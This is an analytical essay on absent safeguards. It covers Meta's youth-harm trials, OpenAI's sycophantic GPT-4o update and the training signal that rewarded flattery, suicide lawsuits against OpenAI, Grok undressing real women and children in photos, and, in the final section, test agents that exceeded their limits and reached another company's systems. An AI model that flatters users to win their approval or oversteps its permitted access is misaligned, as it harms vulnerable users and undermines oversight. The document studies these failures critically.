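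These results count against the claim that changing the ranking formula would quickly have made American politics calmer. But the experiments could not test the mechanism that worried the Polish and Spanish parties. If politicians write angrier posts because the formula rewards anger, everyone sees those posts, including people whose feeds a researcher has altered. An experiment on individual users measures only the effect of changing their feeds while publishers and parties keep posting as before.

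Bagchi and colleagues (2024) raised another problem in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?* Facebook's emergency measures were in force during part of the experiment, so the "normal" feed differed from Facebook's usual one. They found that the share of misinformation in people's news feeds fell by at least 24 percent while the measures were in force. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it limits what the results imply about Facebook's usual ranking. The drop also suggests that the emergency measures worked, which makes Facebook's decision to switch some of them off harder to defend.

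Newer experiments, mostly on other platforms, have produced mixed results. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) audited Twitter's ranking and found that it amplified hostile posts about political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to reorder feeds on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people fewer hostile posts warmed their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

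That effect is small for one person but could matter across a country if it lasts. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching people from a chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks moved some of their political opinions to the right. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, apparently because they kept following accounts they had found through the ranking. This could help explain why the 2020 experiments, which only removed the ranking, found so little. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party.

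The evidence for YouTube is more reassuring. For *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people slanted or balanced recommendations on a site built to resemble YouTube. Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on policy opinions, though the study could not measure the effects of years of exposure.

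### What the trials of 2026 disclosed

The 2026 court cases were about a different harm, to the mental health and safety of children and teenagers, and mostly about different features. They also produced better evidence of what executives knew, because lawyers could question the executives under oath.

After young users had spent a fixed period in the app, Instagram's "Take a Break" feature suggested that they pause. An internal document revealed that at one point only 1.8 percent of teenagers used it (Michigan Public, 2026). Teenagers had to turn it on themselves, and Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, testified that the company knew fewer people would use it that way (The Jerusalem Post).

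Meta made the feature the default on teenagers' accounts in late 2024. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that this made the early figures "entirely moot", but a lawyer for the states pointed out that the states had sued Meta the year before. Meta had already built the feature, so making it the default would have taken little engineering. The likely drawback for Meta was that teenagers would spend less time on Instagram, which was the purpose of the feature. The feature's benefit is less certain, because Mosseri said the messages had helped less than Meta hoped, and anyone can dismiss them.

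Other testimony is harder to interpret. Fogu acknowledged that a slide for Instagram's leaders no longer included a figure showing that teenagers saw 1.5 times as much bullying, hate, nudity and similar content as adults. When Meta's lawyer questioned him, he said the figure was on another slide. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Facebook and Instagram, said safety was "not a meaningful priority" and effective changes were hard to get adopted (Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026)). He was describing what he had seen himself, but he left in 2021, before Meta introduced separate accounts for teenagers.

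Unsealed documents also described Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which Meta asked people to leave Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta stopped the project (TechSpot). Meta doubted the result because bad publicity about social media might have led participants to expect to feel better. That objection is sensible, since participants knew they had left Facebook, but it was a reason to design a better study rather than end the work.

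The first jury verdicts came in March. In Los Angeles, jurors found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman, known as Kaley, who had used their products since childhood. They awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed appeals in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). YouTube argued at trial that it is not a social media platform. Both companies cited Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay.

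A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). In August, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Ortutay and Yu (2026)).

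The biggest case was settled in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. Meta denied the states' allegations but agreed to pay them up to $17 billion over ten years. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the safeguards Meta accepted for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., an optional feed without personalized ranking, and an independent auditor.

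Many individual cases have ended without a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta in July, days before trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In October, Meta settled with another teenager during the trial (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*). Thousands of similar suits remain. A settlement is poor evidence of fault, because a company may pay just to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

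### Harm without a crash

Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Like pollution, this harm is harder to trace to its source than the deaths in the Uber and Boeing crashes. After a crash, investigators know who died and when, and they can usually trace the physical causes. A depressed teenager may also have trouble at school or at home, and nobody can know how she would have fared without Instagram. Biedscheid called Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of the state's teenage mental health crisis (Tech Policy Press).

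A company that leaves out a safeguard against an uncertain harm has a better defense than one that ignores a known danger of a crash. The legal scholar Eric Goldman pointed out during the Los Angeles trial that evidence that Meta sought engagement does not prove it addicted anyone or caused a particular injury (Tech Policy Press). But Facebook and YouTube controlled most of the data and experiments that could have settled the doubt, and Meta left it unresolved when it stopped Project Mercury.

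Slow, scattered harm also weakens the incentives that Carlsmith's version of the argument from developer competence depends on. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but Meta settled more than eight years after the 2018 ranking change and nearly three years after the states sued. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

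In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate case about deceiving Facebook users over privacy and content moderation (Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026)). If the order survives any appeal, New Mexico, which has about two million people, will collect more than all the states in the August settlement combined.

The August settlement also shows how much competition affects a company's willingness to adopt safeguards. Meta said about 30 percent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying the same amount between them (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). If rivals agree to similar steps, the default daily limit for minors on Meta's apps falls from two hours to one. Meta may partly want to burden its rivals, but it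 has agreed that a one-hour limit is feasible and will adopt one only if they do too.

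## ChatGPT's over-agreeable update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two published accounts of the update. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28.

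OpenAI used people's reactions to train the model that wrote the replies, whereas Facebook had used them to choose among posts that other people wrote. The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company released the update even though some of its testers had doubts. Companies' accounts of their own failures deserve some suspicion, but OpenAI had little to gain from inventing this part.

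### How users' approval entered the training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who rate their answers instead of giving better ones. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test of the April update in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

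OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

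The new signal from user ratings was reasonable to try, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A simplified model shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the total reward for a reply is

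$$R = (1 - w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the score from the primary signal, $r_{\text{thumbs}}$ is the score from user ratings, and $w$ is the weight on the ratings. A user plans to put his savings into a hopeless business. The model can give a candid reply, which scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on ratings, or a flattering one, which scores 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose also that other changes, such as better use of what ChatGPT remembers about him, make the flattering reply more personal and raise its primary score to 0.6. All these numbers are invented, and $w$ is 0.3 once OpenAI adds the ratings.

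| Version of the training | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| With user ratings only | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| With the other changes only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With both | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The candid reply scores higher unless both changes are in place. An engineer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong, so OpenAI needed to test the combined model for flattery.

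### What the release checks found

OpenAI did test the combined model, in several ways:

| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
| Expert testers | How the model comes across in conversation | Some worried about its tone and style, and some felt its behavior was slightly off |
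| Comparison test with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | Whether the model flatters people or agrees too readily | No such test in the release process |

OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they were designed mainly to assess the risk of deliberate misuse, while sycophancy mainly harms people who use the model in good faith. OpenAI also tested for some other kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

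The comparison test, which gave some users the new version, had a worse problem because one of its measures was how often users clicked thumbs-up, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to get those clicks. A more flattering model would be expected to do well. Zuckerberg made a similar mistake when he judged a remedy for Facebook's engagement measure by its effect on that measure.

The expert testers were the check most likely to notice the problem. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch to catch faults that automated tests and comparison tests might miss. Some of these testers had doubts about the April 2025 update. OpenAI considered holding it back but launched it because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

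The testers' warning was vague, though. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and their feeling that the model was slightly off was much weaker evidence than the Boeing employee's question about a single failed sensor. Testers may have had similar feelings about earlier updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped a release whenever somebody disliked the tone would release very little.

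OpenAI had options besides launching or abandoning the update. It could have asked the testers to work out what bothered them, or spent a few days giving the model bad ideas to see whether it praised them. No public launch date was at stake, because OpenAI expected the update to be so subtle that it didn't plan to announce it. But it let good results from the other checks outweigh the testers' concerns, even though the testers' check was the one meant to find what the others missed.

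### What OpenAI already knew about sycophancy

Researchers at Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had reported in 2023 that five leading chatbots were sycophantic, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. That finding alone was a good reason to be careful about training on users' ratings.

OpenAI knew about the risk from its own work. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company's Model Spec, a published set of rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Longterm Wiki's copy of the first account links to this rule in a version dated April 11, two weeks before the update.

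OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no pre-release test of whether models followed it. The people studying the problem had not yet turned their work into a release test, which resembles the way knowledge about MCAS was scattered around Boeing. In its second account, published a week after the update, OpenAI said it was already adding sycophancy tests to the release process. That suggests a basic test would not have taken much work, though a good one might take much longer to develop.

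The case fits two of the three kinds of absent safeguard, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and overruled the testers. OpenAI hasn't named the people who made the decision, but its account makes clear that they knew about the testers' concerns. They misjudged what those concerns meant, and nothing in the account suggests that they expected harm and accepted it.

### The withdrawal and the promised changes

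OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and monitored its use over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

This quick response supports LeCun's view that developers can notice and correct mistakes, but it depended on the fault being obvious to many people at once. A model that flattered only lonely or deluded users might have stayed in use much longer.

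OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison had called that post "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) welcomed the second one, comparing it to a good engineering report on a system failure. In it, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the comparison tests look good
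- give more weight to testers who talk to the model
- improve its automated tests and its comparison tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release
- announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

The first promise would have stopped the April update if OpenAI had applied it to the testers' doubts.

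### Whether later releases kept the promises

OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to test for sycophancy. It released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, included results for sycophancy. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 was a significant improvement over GPT-4o on sycophancy and emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025).

It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI now listens to testers who have doubts about a model. The public may never hear about it if the company delays a release because of those doubts, and probably won't hear about it if the company overrules the testers and nothing goes wrong. The April decision became public only because the update failed and OpenAI chose to explain why.

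OpenAI still faces commercial pressure to please users. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said OpenAI could now relax most of these restrictions, and that a new version would let people choose a personality more like the one they had liked in GPT-4o.

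The drawback Altman described is real, since a chatbot that treats every user as fragile is worse for most of them. He also said that ChatGPT would act like a friend only if the user wanted it to. But users' wishes are a poor guide to whether a chatbot is too agreeable, because people tend to like sycophancy. The Decoder reports that one OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned".

### The reported rush before GPT-4o's first launch

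OpenAI first released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google was due to present new versions of its Gemini model. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over the death of their son, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google. They say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm.

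The Raines base the claim about the single week on press reports. They quote an OpenAI employee as saying that the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". They also quote a description of the catastrophic-risk team's testing as "squeezed". OpenAI told the Washington Post in July 2024 that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that the company had not cut corners on safety.

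The Raines' allegation about Altman's role is unproven. If it is true, this is a clearer case of a company overruling a safeguard than the April update was, because the staff asked for something specific and the company refused it over a rival's schedule. The employees' remarks are better evidence that the testing was rushed than that it missed anything important.

It is also uncertain whether more time would have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy. The team whose work was rushed looks for catastrophic dangers, such as help with building weapons, and OpenAI still had no sycophancy test in its release process eleven months later.

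### The lawsuits over suicide and self-harm

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of talking to ChatGPT about his distress. His parents sued in August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and drew him deeper into despair when a trusted person might have encouraged him to get help.

Adam died two weeks before the April update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. The case concerns GPT-4o as it was before the update, and OpenAI responded to the update's problems by restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o.

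The Raines claim that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm twice, to keep people talking. They quote three versions:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources where applicable, but do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 12, 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content; ChatGPT should take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm, and must not encourage or enable self-harm |

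The wording did change, but the Raines may be overstating the first rule when they say it made ChatGPT refuse any discussion of suicide. The passage they quote covers requests for harmful content, which is different from a frightened person admitting to suicidal thoughts. Their complaint is also inconsistent, since they write elsewhere in it that the later rules required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests.

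Another reason for the change is that someone in despair who receives only "I can't answer that" may feel rejected. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended a middle course, in which ChatGPT would immediately say that it is not human and can't provide the necessary support, then direct the person to someone they trust or a crisis line.

The instruction never to quit the conversation is harder to defend because it kept vulnerable people in long conversations, where ChatGPT's protections were least reliable. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness on the day the Raines sued. It wrote that the chatbot might correctly mention a crisis line at first, but that after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

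Bing's trouble with long conversations gave OpenAI reason to test GPT-4o in long conversations before launch, but the Raines infer from the GPT-5 system card that OpenAI had tested its safety mostly with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions in that kind of test, and 73.5 percent in a later OpenAI test that used conversations of several turns. The later test may also have used harder examples, so length may not explain the whole difference.

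In February 2026, OpenAI announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). That was three years after Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI could already detect the danger but did not act on it. Fortune reported that the company's systems identified 377 messages in Adam's conversations as self-harm content. The complaint contrasts this with ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce copyrighted books. If the systems flagged these messages at the time and nothing followed, OpenAI lacked a safeguard that responded to its own warnings.

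OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, quoted by Claims Journal (2025), it says he had shown serious risk factors for several years before using the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. Its lawyers add that he disguised his intentions to get around the warnings. They also attribute the harm to his "misuse" of the service, citing the user agreement (IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*).

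In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the family quoted selected parts of the chats, and says it gave the court the full transcripts. Adam's earlier difficulties make it hard to establish what caused his death. The argument about misuse is weaker as a defense of the design, because OpenAI could have foreseen that some teenagers in distress would break the terms of service.

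Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs claim OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". This is so far only an allegation, but such a warning would be much more specific than the doubts OpenAI has described about the April 2025 update.

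In February 2026, a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI into one proceeding in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after the sycophantic update. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts, which would mean that OpenAI's later safeguards also failed him.

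Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and rushing from one model to the next without enough testing. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI's accounts of the April update describe a failure to control sycophancy rather than a plan to encourage it.

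A central question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Under strict product liability, the families could win by proving that a defective design caused the harm, even if OpenAI had been careful. If ChatGPT is a service, they would have to rely on claims such as negligence, and what OpenAI's staff knew before each release would matter much more.

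## Grok's image editing without the usual limits

Safety staff at the social network X repeatedly warned managers that AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. On December 29, 2025, X launched a feature for editing photos with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People used it to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results on X.

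Other companies already offered similar image tools, so this case allows a direct comparison between developers.

### The limits that rivals used

The biggest AI companies typically placed strict limits on making and editing images to prevent child sexual abuse material and fake pictures of celebrities, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told them that Grok was "completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works".

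Rivals' limits varied, and some were loosening. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, said most companies had at first avoided realistic images of real people, but these guardrails were now coming down as companies tried to show growth. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes tests by Wired in which ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused, while Google's Gemini gave mixed results. Wired ran those tests about five months after the scandal, which may have made rivals stricter.

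The evidence therefore supports the standard that a mainstream image tool should refuse to sexualize real people, above all children, though it doesn't show that every rival refused to edit photos of real people in late 2025. Grok's users quickly found that it had no "adequate guardrails against undressing images of minors", as Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn put it in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI Allow Grok to Enable Digital Sexual Abuse*.

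### Relaxed rules and ignored warnings

xAI had once been more careful. It originally advised several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 this had changed, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues. Staff had to sign a waiver about working with sexual content, and xAI released Ani, a flirtatious AI companion with instructions to demand the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.

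xAI deliberately relaxed its rules on sexual content, apparently to attract users. It could have done this without letting Grok undress real people, and it had plenty of notice that Grok would do so. One anonymous person who worked with the image generator often saw such requests from the spring of 2025 onward, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. The problem was also public by June, when a post on X about Grok's edits of women's photos got more than 27 million views.

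X's own filters offered little protection. It usually found child sexual abuse material by matching images against a database of known illegal ones, which would not include a picture Grok had just made. Two people said that X's safety teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size alone doesn't explain the failure with images. A small group of senior staff was responsible for other widespread harms, and three of them announced their departures in early December, just before the launch. X had also cut its safety engineers by 80 percent after Musk bought the network in 2022, according to Australia's online safety regulator.

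Former employees have been harsher about xAI. One told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," The Decoder reports. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* quotes another of The Verge's sources, who blamed Grok's turn to sexual content partly on the company letting its safety team go. Unhappy former employees may exaggerate, and the first remark isn't literally true if xAI had even two people working on safety.

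Devin Kim, a former engineer, says in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety (Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). He alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts" (quoted in Carrier Management (2026)). These allegations are unproven, and a general warning about unlawful acts is weaker evidence than the warning from X's safety teams, who named the kind of image that Grok later produced.

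This case involves all three kinds of absent safeguard. xAI disabled some of its protections when it relaxed its rules on sexual material, X never built a filter that could recognize newly made abuse images, and managers overruled the staff who warned them.

### How many images Grok made

The two main estimates use different samples. The New York Times (2026) describes both methods, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the detailed counts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit.

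| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 that Grok posted from January 1 to 7 | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million made from December 29 to January 8 |
| Method | One AI model picked out images of women and another picked out sexual ones; people checked a selection | AI-assisted sorting with manual review |
| Found in the sample | Not given here | 12,995 sexualized images (65 percent), including 101 of children |
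| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days | About 3 million sexualized images of men, women and children, including about 23,000 of children, in 11 days |

The CCDH figure for children comes from scaling up 101 images:

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}000$$

With a count that small, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if everyone's age was judged correctly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the estimate as a minimum and calls all of the images child sexual abuse material. Both claims are too strong, because the true number could be lower than the estimate, and the CCDH counted sexualized images that appeared to show children, some of which may not meet the legal definition.

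Neither estimate measures consent. Some of the adults may have been imaginary, and some users may have edited pictures of themselves. But even if only a tenth of the 3 million images showed real people who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This doesn't answer the CCDH's criticism. His statement could be true even if the CCDH is right, because an image can sexualize a child without showing nudity.

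### Sixteen days to a partial repair

xAI's first response was to insist that "legacy media lies", according to Salvaggio (2026). X's safety team then announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Neither statement changed what the tool could do.

On January 9, Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images (Nolan (2026)). Critics complained that xAI was merely charging for the abuse. Users without a subscription could still edit images and digitally undress people, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

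X announced a more direct remedy on January 14, saying it had taken measures to prevent "the Grok account" from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for subscribers (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*). It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The same day, Musk asked on X whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation".

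TechSpot reports that The Verge found free accounts could still use Grok to undress real women in images in Britain, one of the countries where X had promised to block this. In the United States, the Washington Post found that the separate Grok app still made such images after X's announcement. Reuters found that Grok would produce sexualized pictures even when the user said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content despite moderation speed improvements* (2026). X was also slow to remove images Grok had already made. On January 15, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online (South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images created*).

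xAI took 16 days to introduce a limit on Grok's image editing, and the limit didn't fully work. It had much more warning than Microsoft, which took ten days to shorten Bing's conversations, or OpenAI, which took four days to begin withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

xAI added a basic filter quickly, but its gaps suggest that a thorough one would have taken more work. A simpler option was to keep photo editing off X until the filter worked. That would have delayed a popular feature but required no new technology.

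### xAI's case for fewer restrictions

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. He accuses rivals of making "woke" chatbots that suppress the truth for ideological reasons. On this view, every filter lets a few engineers decide what others may say or see, so a company needs a good reason to add one. Musk called attempts to stop the undressing images an "excuse for censorship", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need for International AI Regulation* (2026).

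Elon Musk said Grok's operating principle is to obey the laws of each country or state, and that it refuses to make anything illegal. In the United States, he said, it may show "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" to people who turn on the adult content setting, much as an R-rated film would. He said that if "adversarial hacking" of a prompt produces something else, xAI fixes the bug. X has also warned users that anyone who asks for an illegal image is to blame for it.

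This argument doesn't justify what Grok did, because the photographs showed real women and children. Users also got the images with a simple request, without hacking. And unlike an ordinary photo editor, Grok makes the picture and publishes it from its own account, so blaming the user is less convincing. Much of the argument is otherwise reasonable, since adults can legally watch nudity in films, and a company whose chatbot refuses to depict it is imposing its own taste.

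xAI made the law the only limit on Grok's image editing but launched the feature without software that could reliably recognize illegal requests, so it fell short of its own standard as well as its rivals'.

### Grok's earlier failures

In July 2025, Grok published a series of antisemitic posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the posts to a change in the chatbot's instructions. The company had told Grok to speak bluntly, according to The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025). Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said the bigger question was whether users had provoked the posts or the instructions had been flawed all along. xAI's explanation suggests the fault lay in the instructions, which the company controlled and could have tested.

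Grok's instructions had already caused trouble in February of that year, when an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said the employee had done this "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune (2025)). Users noticed because xAI let the public read Grok's instructions, which is a good safeguard. But one person should not have been able to change what Grok told everyone without a colleague's approval.

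Also in July, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card and took more than a month to publish one. Other leading developers usually publish theirs at launch. Without one, outsiders couldn't check whether xAI had done the safety tests. If it had, writing up the results would have taken little work.

These failures had more than one cause. xAI reversed and disowned the February instruction, and there is no sign that anyone there wanted Grok to praise Nazis or sexualize children. But xAI did choose to relax its rules on sexual content and to favor a blunter chatbot, a preference that probably led to the July instructions.

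They are connected because xAI kept loosening Grok's limits with very few people to check the effects. The company's recruiting after the scandal supports this explanation, because it sought more safety staff, including someone to build software that detects abusive content and threats to children.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation into X on January 12, 2026, and by October 14 had not reached even provisional findings (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). It has narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints about such content, after X fixed an unrelated fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. The investigation does not cover xAI because Ofcom decided in February that the company was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert). Jess Asato,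 a member of Parliament, is separately seeking a court order for permanent safeguards in Grok, after users made sexualized images of her (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, 2026).

The European Union began its investigation on January 26. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. EU law already required X to report on such risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The investigation was still open in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

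In the United States, California's attorney general is investigating. By June, the city of Baltimore, a group of teenagers and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, had sued xAI or X (InternetUA, *Порушення закону*, 2026). In September, a woman who was sexually abused as a child alleged that Grok had used pictures of her to make new illegal ones (Robins-Early, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*, 2026).

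Carlsmith expects public anger, regulation and lost business to make developers careful. In this case, the anger came within days, but average daily downloads of Grok's app from January 1 to 19 were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about the app's place in the app store rankings. The scandal may not have caused all of that growth, since xAI was also promoting a new model. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, but any fine would come long after the rise in downloads.

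## Safeguards missing from internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools, had gone beyond their intended limits and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This happened even though OpenAI had far more safety staff than xAI and a published safety framework that sets out which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it requires before a release. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30.

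In these cases the damage happened during testing, which Pinker advised doing thoroughly before giving an AI system control over anything. The tests count as deployment, like Uber's trials on public roads, because the systems could affect people outside the company.

### The protections OpenAI left out

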